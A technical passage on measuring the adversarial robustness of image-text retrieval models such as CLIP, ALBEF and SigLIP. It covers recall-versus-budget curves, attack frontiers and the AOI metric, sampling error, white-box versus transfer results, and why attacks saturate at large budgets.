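On the classifiers in AttackBench, APGD combined with the budget search was as good at finding small perturbations as attacks built to minimise distance, and better than most of them on the small CIFAR-10 images. The implementation mattered more than the choice between these approaches. Two implementations of APGD scored 97% and 39.1% on ImageNet with the l-infinity norm, where 100% means matching the best known result on every image. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two used different loss functions by default.

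A recall curve also depends on how long each attack runs, so Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of iterations or model calls. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. They estimate that white-box attacks on classifiers at 8/255 usually converge in under 100 or under 1,000 iterations, depending on the case. Ten iterations, a common setting for retrieval attacks, may well be too few for a curve meant to show the worst case.

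### When the attack changes the whole gallery

In image-to-text retrieval, each image is a separate query, so changing one doesn't affect the others. In text-to-image retrieval, all captions are matched against the same image gallery, so the critical budget depends on how the attacker may change the gallery.

Suppose the attacker knows the caption and may prepare a new gallery for it. In a dual encoder, an image's score doesn't depend on the other images, so the attacker can cause a failure at R@1 by changing only two images, lowering the score of the correct one and raising the score of a wrong one. The critical budget is the smallest one at which their order flips. The wrong image that starts in second place is a natural choice, though another image's score may be easier to raise.

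Studies that perturb every gallery image usually prepare one gallery for all captions. On Flickr30k, this means one set of 1,000 perturbed images must lower recall across 5,000 captions. A change that makes retrieval fail for one caption can help it succeed for another, so an attacker who adapts the gallery to each caption can push recall at least as low as any shared gallery can.

The tester has to keep or replace a shared gallery as a whole. If the gallery made at a smaller budget gives lower recall, it stays in use at the larger budget. Successes can't be kept query by query, because the resulting recall may be lower than any single gallery can produce. For example, if the gallery made at 2/255 defeats only caption A and the one made at 4/255 defeats only caption B, each leaves a recall of 50% on those two captions. Combining the successes would give 0%, although perhaps no single gallery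 defeats both.

Minimum-norm attacks have the same problem. A tester could find a separate minimum distance for each picture, but only some of the perturbed pictures would fit within a given budget, and replacing the others with their clean versions would change the rankings for many captions. The tester would have to rank the whole gallery again at each budget, so a sweep over budgets is the practical choice.

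### The best result of many attacks

No attack is the best on every image. If one attack defeats the first 50 of 100 queries and another defeats the last 50, each leaves 50% recall, but an attacker who can try both leaves none. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to take the best result for each input before averaging. AttackBench does this on a large scale, with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all on classifiers. For each image $x$ it keeps the smallest distance that any attack $a$ in the pool $\mathcal{A}$ found:

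$$d_{a^*}(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}d_a(x)$$

In its successor, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) call the curve that results from these distances the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, and thus the tightest available upper bound on true accuracy. An attack outside the pool could still lower it.

To score a single attack, both benchmarks compare the area under its curve with the area under the frontier. Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be accuracy under attack $a$, and let $\epsilon_{\min}$ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The area is

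$$A_a=\int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

and a stronger attack has a smaller area. It has a simple meaning, because it equals the average distance that the attack needs, with zero for images the model already gets wrong and $\epsilon_{\min}$ as the cap for the rest. Replacing accuracy with recall gives the average critical budget of the queries, up to the same cap.

The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) rescales the area so that 1 means a match with the frontier at every budget:

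$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}-A_{a^*}}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy, and $\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}$ is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded within the range. The formula printed in AttackBench uses accuracy at the end of the range in place of $\rho(0)$, but the paper's text describes clean accuracy, so reimplementations of the index should use the version above.

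For a model with a clean recall of 60% and a frontier that reaches zero at 4 levels, the full area is 2.4. If the areas are 0.8 for the frontier and 1.2 for an attack, the AOI is (2.4 − 1.2)/(2.4 − 0.8), or 75%. But $\epsilon_{\min}$ depends on the most resistant query. If one such query extended the range to 16 levels and the two areas stayed almost the same, the AOI would rise to about 95%. A high AOI can therefore hide sizeable differences at small budgets.

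Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the area under the curve is a poor measure for comparing models because it depends on clean accuracy. Scionis and colleagues propose a separate Defense Optimality Index for ranking models.

They also build sets of attacks that approximate the frontier with a fixed number of passes per image. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that would raise the average AOI most per added pass. With the l-infinity norm, tripling the passes per image from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the sets' mean AOI only from 99.29% to 99.57% on 13 classifiers that were not used to choose the attacks.

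Scionis and colleagues compared these sets with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that testers normally run at one budget. With 12,000 passes, the sets' AOI was at least as high as AutoAttack's on 10 of the 13 classifiers. At the usual single budget, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. The comparison of whole curves may be a little unfair to AutoAttack, because its curve joins results at ten budgets with straight lines, which overstates the area wherever the real curve drops steeply and then levels off. For the l-infinity norm, the new method's attacks are hardly stronger than AutoAttack's, so its main benefit is that it produces the whole curve.

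Because the pool keeps the smallest distance for each image, extra passes can only lower the measured curve. A tester can start with a run that uses little compute and stop there if accuracy is already too low. The pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so a model with hidden or distorted gradients can still look more robust than it is.

### Budgets, rounding and image size

A grid of budgets should include zero and be finest where recall falls fastest. Risse and colleagues trace the common choices of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 to the 256 levels of ordinary images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of vision-language models outside retrieval, uses 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling the budget at each step covers a wide range with few attacks, but misses nearly the whole decline in recall if most queries fail below 2/255.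 Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until attacks succeed on every input.

Attacks compute with fractions of a level, but ordinary image files store whole levels. A change of 0.4 levels disappears when rounded to the nearest level, and a change of 1.5 levels may become 2 and exceed the budget. Whole-number budgets avoid the second problem. The tester should still round the attacked images and rank them again, especially after a minimum-norm attack, whose images are so close to the point where retrieval fails that rounding can undo the attack. It also helps to measure the final perturbation. The study of model confidence measured its stored images and found a largest change of exactly 8/255 in every test condition, as intended.

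The budget can also apply to the image either before or after resizing. A photograph may be 500 pixels wide, while the model takes an input of 224 by 224. Applying the budget after resizing tests an attacker who controls the model's input directly. Someone who uploads a photo controls the original pixels, and resizing then blends neighbouring changes. If resizing takes weighted averages with no negative weights, the largest change cannot grow, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Methods with some negative weights, such as bicubic resizing, can make a change slightly larger. A recall curve measured for one kind of attacker shouldn't be used for the other, and an attack on the original photo should include the resizing step in its gradient.

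### How many queries are enough?

Recall from a sample of queries has a sampling error. For $n$ independent queries and a recall of $R$, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

| Recall under attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10% | ±1.9 points | ±0.8 points |
| 1% | ±0.6 points | ±0.3 points |

The 1,000 image queries of Flickr30k therefore give a margin of error of about three points either way at 50% recall. Its 5,000 caption queries are less informative than the last column suggests, because each picture has five captions, which tend to fail together. Their margin at 50% recall is between 1.4 and 3.1 points, depending on how strongly the results for captions of the same picture are correlated.

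A tester can save computation by attacking a random subset of the image queries, but should keep the full gallery of captions. A smaller gallery contains fewer wrong captions that could outrank the right one, so it raises recall at every budget.

Researchers usually test two models on the same queries, so the difference in recall is more precise than the models' separate margins of error suggest. Suppose recall on 1,000 queries is 50% for one model and 48% for the other. With independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.4 points. If the models share the same queries and their results differ on only 60, with the first model alone succeeding on 40 and the second alone on 20, the margin is about 1.5 points, and the two-point gap is probably real.

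More queries shrink this random error but do nothing about a weak attack, which pushes measured recall upward however large the sample is.

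## How fast does recall fall in models without a defence?

The smallest budget that makes a query fail depends mainly on how far the right answer's similarity score is above the next best and how quickly that lead shrinks as pixels change. A strong white-box attack on undefended CLIP leaves almost no recall at 4/255 and probably very little at 2/255. Attacks computed on a different model reduce recall much less, and for many pairs of models, quadrupling the budget barely makes them more effective.

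### Margins and slopes

For an image query, let the margin $m$ be the similarity of the best correct caption minus the K-th highest similarity among the wrong ones. The query succeeds while the margin is positive. A small change to the pixels can lower the margin by at most the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes. This sum is the l1 norm of the margin's gradient. To a first approximation, the query fails when

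$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla m\|_1>m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \epsilon^*\approx\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_1}$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a hypothetical query with a margin of 0.04 and a gradient norm of 10 has a critical budget of about 0.04/10 = 0.004, or 1/255. The norm is a sum over CLIP's 150,528 input values, so even a norm of 10 means an average slope of only about 0.00007.

If every query has a gradient norm of 10, each level of budget reduces every margin by about 0.039. Recall is then the share of queries whose original margin is larger than the total reduction. The table compares two hypothetical models that answer every query correctly without an attack and have the same average margin, 0.04. One has margins spread evenly between 0.03 and 0.05, the other between 0 and 0.08.

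| Budget | Recall, margins 0.03 to 0.05 | Recall, margins 0 to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5/255 | 100% | 75% |
| 1/255 | 54% | 51% |
| 1.5/255 | 0% | 26% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 2% |

Recall in the model with similar margins holds at first and then drops sharply, while recall in the other model falls steadily from the start. The two models would look almost the same if tested only at a budget of 1/255.

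Slopes differ between queries too. A query with a margin of 0.08 and a gradient norm of 2 would not fail until the perturbation budget reached about 10/255, and a few such queries are enough to give a recall curve a long tail.

In text-to-image retrieval, the margin is the difference between two images' similarities to the caption. An attacker who tailors the gallery to that caption can change both images, so the gradient norms add up. If each similarity has a gradient norm of 8, a perturbation of 0.04/16, or about 0.6/255, removes a margin of 0.04. In image-to-text retrieval, both similarities depend on the same pixels, so their gradients partly cancel when the captions are alike. The usual text-to-image tests don't give the attacker the full advantage of tailoring, because the same perturbed gallery is used for every caption.

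By the same estimate, random noise does little damage because its effects mostly cancel out. If all slopes have the same size, the typical effect of random signs is smaller than the worst case by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. Noise of 64/255 would then shift the margin in the first example by about 0.006, while a well-chosen change of 1/255 removes the whole margin of 0.04. Real slopes are unequal, which narrows the gap, but it remains wide in practice. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *HV-Attack* that random noise of 64/255 only slightly lowered the recall of a fine-tuned CLIP retriever.

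The estimate is rough because the slopes change as the attack alters the image. It is too low when another correct caption ranks just below the best one, because the attack must push both down, and too high when another wrong caption is easier to raise than the one in K-th place. For ALBEF and TCL, the estimate covers only the ranking by embeddings, and their matching step can still reorder the shortlist.

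### White-box attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255

Ten-step PGD at 2/255, a common baseline, already makes CLIP fail on more than half of the queries it otherwise gets right. On COCO, Liu and colleagues report attack success rates at R@1 of 54.79% for image-to-text and 66.85% for text-to-image retrieval against CLIP ViT-B/16. These rates count only queries that CLIP gets right without the attack, so a clean image-to-text R@1 of 50%, for example, would fall to about 23%.

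Isolating the effect of the budget requires two tests that match in everything else. The closest match is between Liu and colleagues' results at 2/255 and Li and colleagues' results at 8/255, both on Flickr30k. Both tests attack only the image, use ten steps of PGD and cover the same four models. The two papers also report almost identical success rates for a separate attack that changes one word and no pixels, which the pixel budget cannot affect. They therefore probably use the same model versions and the same way of counting, although their results still come from separate runs.

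The table gives the ASR at R@1 in percent, with image-to-text first and text-to-image second. CLIP ResNet uses the convolutional encoder ResNet-101. The COCO column uses the same budget as the first column but a different dataset.

| Model | Flickr30k, 2/255, Liu and colleagues | Flickr30k, 8/255, Li and colleagues | COCO, 2/255, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 52.45 / 58.65 | 93.74 / 94.43 | 76.70 / 86.30 |
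| TCL | 77.87 / 79.48 | 99.37 / 99.33 | 59.58 / 69.53 |
| CLIP ViT | 70.92 / 78.61 | 69.33 / 84.79 | 54.79 / 66.85 |
| CLIP ResNet | 86.46 / 92.25 | 89.78 / 93.04 | 76.99 / 84.20 |

ALBEF's recall falls as the margin argument predicts. PGD defeats about half of its correct image queries at 2/255 and nearly all of them at 8/255. In the MAA paper, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on ALBEF for 40 steps at 4/255 and got intermediate success rates of 87.17% for image-to-text retrieval and 90.01% for text-to-image retrieval.

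CLIP ViT is an exception, because the attack's image-to-text success rate is slightly lower at 8/255 than at 2/255. The true rate cannot fall as the budget grows, so the attack at 8/255 must have missed some queries that it could have defeated.

Stronger attacks confirm this. In the MAA paper's image-only tests on CLIP ViT at 4/255, again with 40 steps, SGA reached 98.04% for image-to-text and 99.00% for text-to-image. VLAttack, which changes the features in each block of the network, reached 99.88% and 99.97%. Even at 2/255, the 250-iteration attack from *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* exceeded 99% for image-to-text. The 69.33% at 8/255 is therefore low because ten-step PGD is a weak attack, and a curve drawn through the table's two budgets would make CLIP look far more robust than it is.

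Tao and colleagues list PGD rates of 52.45% and 58.65% against ALBEF in a table for 8/255. These rates and the transfer results in the same row exactly match those that Liu and colleagues report at 2/255. The row is much more likely to have been copied than to match by coincidence, so the table is not evidence that ALBEF withstands PGD at 8/255.

The COCO results are also puzzling, because PGD alone does worse on COCO than on Flickr30k against both versions of CLIP and against TCL. COCO's test gallery has five times as many captions, so the margin between the right caption and the closest wrong one should be smaller. Attacks that change words do succeed more often on COCO. Against CLIP ViT, changing one word succeeds on 45.06% of image queries on COCO and 28.34% on Flickr30k. Co-Attack, which changes pixels as well, reaches 97.98% on COCO and 93.25% on Flickr30k. The PGD rates of 55% and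 67% for CLIP on COCO therefore probably understate how much recall an attacker can remove at 2/255.

The ranking of the models is no more stable. At 2/255, ALBEF looks the most robust of the four on Flickr30k but is one of the two weakest on COCO. CLIP ResNet loses more than CLIP ViT in every column, but ten-step PGD misses too many successful attacks to establish which is more robust.

Retrieval studies rarely test budgets below 2/255, so it is harder to say how much recall is lost there. The closest evidence here comes from classification. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) attacked the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP as a classifier at 1/255. Its average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 59.88% to 17.38% under ten-step PGD, and to 1.74% under a stronger test with two versions of APGD. Retrieval margins are different, but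 if they are close to these, recall falls most steeply below 1/255.

### One perturbation for every image

Universal perturbations are weaker than perturbations made for each image, since one pattern cannot match the signs of every image's gradient. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) computes universal perturbations on CLIP ViT-B/16 with a method called ETU, using a budget of 12/255 and 100 iterations. ETU optimises both the whole pattern and random crops of it enlarged to full size, so that each region is harmful by itself.

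Even this weaker attack removes most of CLIP's recall. The variant that did best against CLIP ViT-B/16 had an ASR at R@1 of 93.13% for image-to-text and 96.13% for text-to-image on Flickr30k. The pattern was computed on the same test images, which might have raised these rates. But the rates were even higher on COCO, at 96.80% and 97.25%, although no COCO images were used to compute the pattern. One would also expect higher rates on COCO because its gallery is larger.

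The next table shows how the success rate of standard ETU depends on K. All rows use Flickr30k at 12/255 and a pattern computed on CLIP ViT-B/16. Only the first row is a white-box test.

| Attacked model | Image-to-text R@1 | R@5 | R@10 | Text-to-image R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.47 | 78.61 | 73.07 | 92.69 | 87.50 | 84.89 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 56.83 | 38.90 | 32.54 | 61.27 | 43.11 | 36.59 |
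| CLIP ResNet-101 | 52.49 | 33.83 | 26.57 | 54.27 | 37.29 | 30.29 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.58 | 7.89 | 5.39 | 33.70 | 16.35 | 11.40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.86 | 9.10 | 5.49 | 28.54 | 14.34 | 9.25 |
| TCL | 18.55 | 7.94 | 5.71 | 21.57 | 8.64 | 5.91 |
| ALBEF | 13.14 | 4.81 | 3.30 | 17.28 | 6.54 | 4.21 |

In the white-box row, the image-to-text rate drops by about 15 points from R@1 to R@10. On COCO the drop is only 8 points (from 93.55% to 85.88%), probably because ten places are a much smaller share of COCO's gallery. The choice of K matters more for weak attacks. Against CLIP ViT-L/14, the transferred pattern defeats one in five correct image queries at R@1 but only about one in eighteen at R@10. A weak attack can move the runner-up above the correct caption when the gap is small, but it seldom moves ten wrong captions above it.

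Text-to-image retrieval is more vulnerable than image-to-text retrieval in every row and at every K. In the white-box test, the gap grows from 4 points at R@1 to 12 points at R@10, probably because an image query has five correct captions and needs only one of them in the top ten.

The ETU paper also varied the budget, applying patterns made on CLIP ViT-B/16 to CLIP ResNet-50 on COCO. The success rate rose with the budget for every method compared. At 12/255, ETU's success rate was 78.55% for image-to-text retrieval and 79.37% for text-to-image, so about a fifth of the correct answers survived even at that budget.

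### SigLIP and the retrieval of knowledge

*HV-Attack* tests a different kind of retrieval, in which a system searches a database for useful passages before answering a question about a picture. The system forms each query by adding the picture's embedding to the question's embedding. Recall at K is the share of queries for which at least one of the top K passages contains a correct answer. Luo and colleagues change only the picture, so the question still helps the system find relevant passages.

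The attack has two stages of 50 steps each, at 8/255. One stage moves the query away from a caption of the original picture and toward the caption of a very different picture. The other moves it away from the original question and toward a passage about the different picture. A simpler 50-step PGD attack, included for comparison, only pushes the picture away from its own caption. The table reports recall itself, in percent, so lower numbers mean more damage.

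| Retriever and dataset | R@5 clean | R@5, simpler attack | R@5, two stages | R@10 clean | R@10, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OK-VQA | 50.57 | 12.76 | 14.00 | 62.25 | 20.77 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned, OK-VQA | 74.63 | 56.92 | 31.81 | 83.31 | 44.19 |
| SigLIP, InfoSeek | 44.47 | 5.35 | 4.37 | 51.89 | 7.29 |
| CLIP ViT-H, InfoSeek | 43.26 | 4.86 | 2.31 | 48.97 | 3.89 |

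At a budget of 8/255, SigLIP, a dual encoder much like CLIP but with a different training objective, keeps about a tenth of its R@5. On the same dataset, the large ViT-H version of CLIP keeps about a twentieth. Both are close to useless at this budget, and they differ by only about two percentage points of recall. The higher numbers for CLIP ViT-L/14 don't show that it is more robust, because they come from OK-VQA, which has different questions and a different database.

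CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on unattacked images to find relevant passages loses a quarter of its R@5 under the simpler attack, while the original version loses three quarters. Luo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to link questions with answers, which makes it depend less on the image alone. Larger margins after training on the task would have the same effect. Much of this resistance disappears under the two-stage attack. The extra steps don't fully explain the drop, because the stage aimed at the question and the passage brings R@5 down to 37.65% when run alone for 50 steps.

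Luo and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps on OK-VQA. Recall and precision both fell as the budget grew. More steps lowered the fine-tuned model's R@5 further, but the decline levelled off by 50 steps per stage. A ten-step test would have overestimated the model's recall at a budget of 8/255.

### How much lower is the damage from transfer attacks?

The two Flickr30k tables used for the white-box comparison also include transfer results. The attack is again ten-step PGD on the image alone, and the numbers are the ASR at R@1, with image-to-text first.

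| Computed on | Tested on | 2/255, Liu and colleagues | 8/255, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | 3.06 / 6.79 | 24.03 / 27.90 |
| TCL | ALBEF | 6.15 / 10.78 | 35.77 / 41.67 |
| CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet | 5.36 / 8.44 | 13.03 / 17.43 |
| CLIP ResNet | CLIP ViT | 1.10 / 6.60 | 5.40 / 12.08 |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT | 8.96 / 13.21 | 10.67 / 15.82 |
| CLIP ViT | ALBEF | 2.50 / 4.93 | 3.13 / 6.48 |

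Over all twelve pairings of the four models, the average image-to-text attack success rate rises from 5.5% at a budget of 2/255 to 11.9% at 8/255. About 88% of the correct answers therefore stay correct at 8/255, whereas white-box PGD makes between 69% and 99% of them wrong at the same budget.

The average combines model pairs with very different results. Quadrupling the perturbation budget multiplies the damage from attacks transferred between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture, by six to eight. Between ALBEF and CLIP ViT, the damage barely changes as the budget grows.

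Most published transfer attacks also change a word in the caption, which lowers recall even when the pixel budget is zero. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran SGA at 8/255 with ten steps of 2/255. Both the budget and the step size are four times those in the test by Liu and colleagues, which used the same dataset and the same limit of one changed word. The word-only rate gives a rough estimate for a pixel budget of zero, although SGA chooses its words somewhat differently. All rates are for image-to-text R@1.

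| Computed on | Tested on | One word, no pixels | SGA, 2/255 | SGA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | 12.64 | 45.42 | 89.67 |
| TCL | ALBEF | 11.89 | 48.91 | 92.60 |
| CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet | 30.40 | 38.76 | 55.56 |
| CLIP ResNet | CLIP ViT | 27.12 | 31.24 | 42.58 |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT | 29.33 | 33.38 | 39.14 |
| CLIP ViT | ALBEF | 9.59 | 13.40 | 22.73 |

When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to CLIP ViT, changing a word accounts for most of the success at both budgets, and perturbing the pixels adds only about ten points at 8/255. A reader who saw only the 39.14% could easily credit it to the perturbed image. The MAA paper reports that at 4/255, SGA attacks computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 had an image-to-text success rate against CLIP ResNet-101 of 44.01% with the word change and 15.33% without it.

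DRA, a 2024 successor to SGA, shows the same split between model families. Its attack success rate when transferring from ALBEF to TCL rises from 49.74% at 2/255 to 91.68% at 8/255, but from ALBEF to CLIP ViT it rises only from 39.14% to 47.12%.

Three 2026 papers ran SGA at 8/255, and their figures give an idea of how much results vary between laboratories. For transfer from CLIP ViT to CLIP ResNet, Chen and colleagues report 55.56%, Li and colleagues 53.26% and Tao and colleagues 52.49%. A difference of two or three points between papers is therefore not evidence of a budget effect, but the rise from 38.76% at 2/255 is too large to attribute to variation between laboratories.

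The choice of attack can matter more than the budget. When SGA is computed on CLIP ViT and tested on ALBEF, the larger budget raises its success rate by about nine points. At 8/255, Li and colleagues raised that rate from 22.42% to 54.33% just by adding random image transformations and running 50 iterations instead of ten. Their own attack reached 87.07%. The attack by Liu and colleagues, computed on CLIP ViT at 2/255, defeats 74.07% of CLIP ResNet's correct image queries, well above SGA's rate at 8/255.

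The MAA paper varies the perturbation budget while holding the text attack fixed, using CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate on Flickr30k. As the budget grew, MAA's lead over the other attacks widened, while the others gained little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary attacks using the larger budget to exploit features that only the surrogate has, which doesn't help them against other models. A flat transfer curve can therefore mean that the attack is specialised to its surrogate.

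### Does it help to attack a similar model?

Results for ALBEF and TCL suggest that similar models share weaknesses, but results within the CLIP family fit this idea less well. ETU's pattern, computed on a Vision Transformer, did more than twice as much damage at R@1 in image-to-text retrieval to the two convolutional models as to the other two Vision Transformers. In the MAA paper's image-only PGD test at 4/255, CLIP ResNet-50 lost 15.20% of its correct image queries to perturbations from CLIP ViT-B/16 and 15.33% to perturbations from CLIP ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 perturbations should have done clearly better if similarity were decisive, so ResNet-50 may simply be easy to attack.

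Image size complicates comparisons between model families. ALBEF and TCL take larger inputs than CLIP, so the ETU and MAA papers resize perturbed images before testing them on the other family. Some of the gap between CLIP and the fused models may come from this resizing rather than from how the models work.

Among these comparisons, only the knowledge-retrieval test includes SigLIP. Luo and colleagues used a ready-made universal pattern from X-Transfer, a 2025 attack on CLIP models, and limited it to 8/255. The pattern cut R@5 on InfoSeek from 44.47% to 24.42% for SigLIP and from 43.26% to 13.49% for CLIP ViT-H. On OK-VQA, R@5 for CLIP ViT-L/14 fell only from 50.57% to 48.14%.

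For BLIP, the available comparison between budgets covers captioning, not retrieval. It uses CIDEr, which measures how well generated captions agree with human ones. BLIP scores 133.3 on clean COCO images. On images that SGA perturbed using ALBEF, it scores 116.0 at 2/255 in the test by Liu and colleagues and 91.4 at 8/255 in the test by Li and colleagues. The larger budget clearly hurts BLIP's captioning more, but CIDEr scores cannot be converted into recall.

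Fu and colleagues found that CLIP models used for classification showed resistance to attacks computed on other CLIP models, which they called proxy adversarial robustness. They computed ten-step PGD attacks on CLIP ViT-B/32 and tested the images on CLIP models with other encoders, none of them adversarially trained. On eight datasets, the other models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy at both 4/255 and 8/255. In tests at 1/255 with all four models as targets, the Vision Transformers were more robust than the ResNets, which agrees with the ETU results for retrieval.

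Transferred PGD attacks give similar results in retrieval. When Li and colleagues ran PGD on CLIP ViT at 8/255, CLIP ResNet kept about 87% of its correct answers for image queries and 83% for captions. But plain PGD transfers poorly. ETU's universal pattern, which also changes only pixels, left CLIP ResNet-50 with 43% of its correct image-to-text answers at 12/255. The attack by Li and colleagues, which changes a word as well as pixels, left CLIP ResNet with about 2% at 8/255. The 75% minimum from Fu and colleagues is for plain PGD in classification, and these retrieval results suggest that stronger transfer attacks would leave less. Resistance to transferred attacks is also little help against an attacker who has the model itself. In the white-box test by Fu and colleagues at 1/255, CLIP ViT-B/32 kept less than a third of its clean accuracy.

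## Why do attacks stop gaining at large budgets?

When recall stops falling as the perturbation budget grows, the attack being tested has stopped gaining, but a different attack could often still lower recall. This flat range of the recall curve is called saturation, and it has four common causes. Recall may already be zero, the attack may be unable to use the extra budget, the model's gradients may not give the attack a useful direction, or, in a transfer test, the perturbations may fit their source model too closely.

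The true curve's value at a budget of 0.5 (about 128/255) can be worked out without running an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that this budget lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. The same holds for image-to-text retrieval. If all 1,000 Flickr30k test images become the same grey rectangle, the model returns the same ranking every time. The top caption belongs to only one of the images, so R@1 is 0.1%. If a measured curve levels off at 20% and stays there up to 128/255, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

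In text-to-image retrieval, if every gallery image is the same grey, all 1,000 images get the same score for a given caption. A program that ranks the correct image by counting only the images with strictly higher scores would then rank it first for every caption and report 100% recall, so the tester should check how the code breaks ties.

### Recall has reached its limit

Once every query fails, recall is zero and the attack success rate (ASR) is 100%, so a larger budget cannot change either. Zero recall is below chance because the attack uses what the model has learned about the right caption to lower that caption's rank.

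Mei and colleagues tested attacks on the Vision Transformer version of CLIP, using the Flickr30k dataset. They compared VEAttack, which uses no captions, with SGA and DRA, which do. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Attack | Image-to-text R@1 | Image-to-text R@10 | Text-to-image R@1 | Text-to-image R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.98 |
| DRA | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.96 |
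| VEAttack | 99.88 | 99.19 | 99.81 | 98.54 |

VEAttack does surprisingly well for an attack on patch tokens, which CLIP's retrieval score doesn't use. It leaves about 0.8% of image queries intact at R@10, close to chance, while SGA leaves about a tenth of that. This fits their objectives, since VEAttack only moves an image away from its original position, which may leave it anywhere relative to its captions, while SGA moves it far from the captions themselves.

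R@1 reaches its limit before R@10 because an R@1 failure requires only one wrong caption to rank above every correct one, while an R@10 failure requires ten. Scoring the same attacked images at a larger K is therefore a simple test of whether the plateau comes from using R@1. If R@10 or the average rank of the best correct caption still gets worse as the budget grows, the attack is still gaining and R@1 no longer reflects it.

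Recall can also level off above zero when part of the query stays clean. In the knowledge-retrieval test by Luo and colleagues, the attack changes the picture but not the question, so recall may settle near the recall from the question alone. Running the system with a grey picture would measure that level, although an attack that steers the query toward wrong passages can push recall below it.

### Comparisons near 0% and 100%

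The gap between 99.88% and 100% in the table is a single query. A rate over all 1,000 image queries could only change in steps of 0.1 points, so 99.88% must be a rate over a subset of them. It matches one failed attack among the 800 or so queries that CLIP gets right without an attack.

When two attacks are tested on the same queries, only the queries where one attack succeeds and the other fails show which is stronger. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would split these queries at least as unevenly between the two attacks. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six queries that favor the same attack, so a single differing query at R@1 is no evidence that either is stronger. At R@10, about eight image queries still retrieve a correct match under VEAttack and one does under SGA. The attacks therefore differ on seven or nine queries, which is just enough to call SGA stronger.

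An ASR of exactly 100% doesn't prove that recall is zero for all similar images. If all $n$ queries fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true recall is about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 queries.

Smaller budgets separate attacks and models better, but a budget can also be too small to distinguish two models. For example, if a second model's margins are all 20% larger than those of the earlier hypothetical model, whose margins run evenly from 0 to 0.08, the two models' recall differs by 0.8 points at 0.1/255, by 8 points at 1/255, by 16 points at 2/255 and not at all at 3/255.

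Even 2/255 is too large a budget for comparing strong attacks on undefended CLIP. At that budget, the attack from *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* has a text-to-image ASR at R@1 of 99.43% on COCO and 98.87% on Flickr30k. Useful comparisons would have to use 1/255 or a fraction of a pixel level, and only an attacker with direct control of the model's input could apply a fraction.

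Transfer tests still separate attacks that score almost the same in a white-box test. In the Flickr30k tests by Tao and colleagues at 8/255, SGA and DRA both have an image-to-text attack success rate of 99.79% against ALBEF, and SA-AET, a 2025 successor, has 99.90%, a difference of one query. When the same attacks are computed on ALBEF and tested against CLIP ViT, SGA reaches 38.04%, DRA 46.63% and SA-AET 54.23%. These rates measure transfer, however, so they don't settle which attack is strongest in the white-box setting.

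### The attack cannot use its budget

Ten-step PGD had almost the same success rate against CLIP ViT at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. Other attacks defeated nearly every query, so a plateau like this comes from the limits of the attack rather than the robustness of the model.

The simplest reason is that the steps are too short. The usual ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel value by at most 5/255. If a tester keeps that setting for larger budgets and starts from the clean image, the attacks at 8/255 and 16/255 can reach the same images, and the curve is flat from 5/255 onward for any model.

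A random start changes little, because it moves a value in the wrong direction as often as in the right one. Let $S$ be the total length of all steps. If the attack always wants to move a value in the same direction, the value ends up on average

$$\bar d=S-\frac{S^2}{4\epsilon}\qquad (S\le 2\epsilon)$$

from the original in that direction, ignoring the ends of the pixel scale. When $S$ is larger than $2\epsilon$, every value reaches its limit. For $S$ = 5/255:

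| Budget | Furthest reach from a clean start | Average useful change from a random start | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 2.0/255 | 100% |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 3.4/255 | 86% |
| 8/255 | 5/255 | 4.2/255 | 53% |
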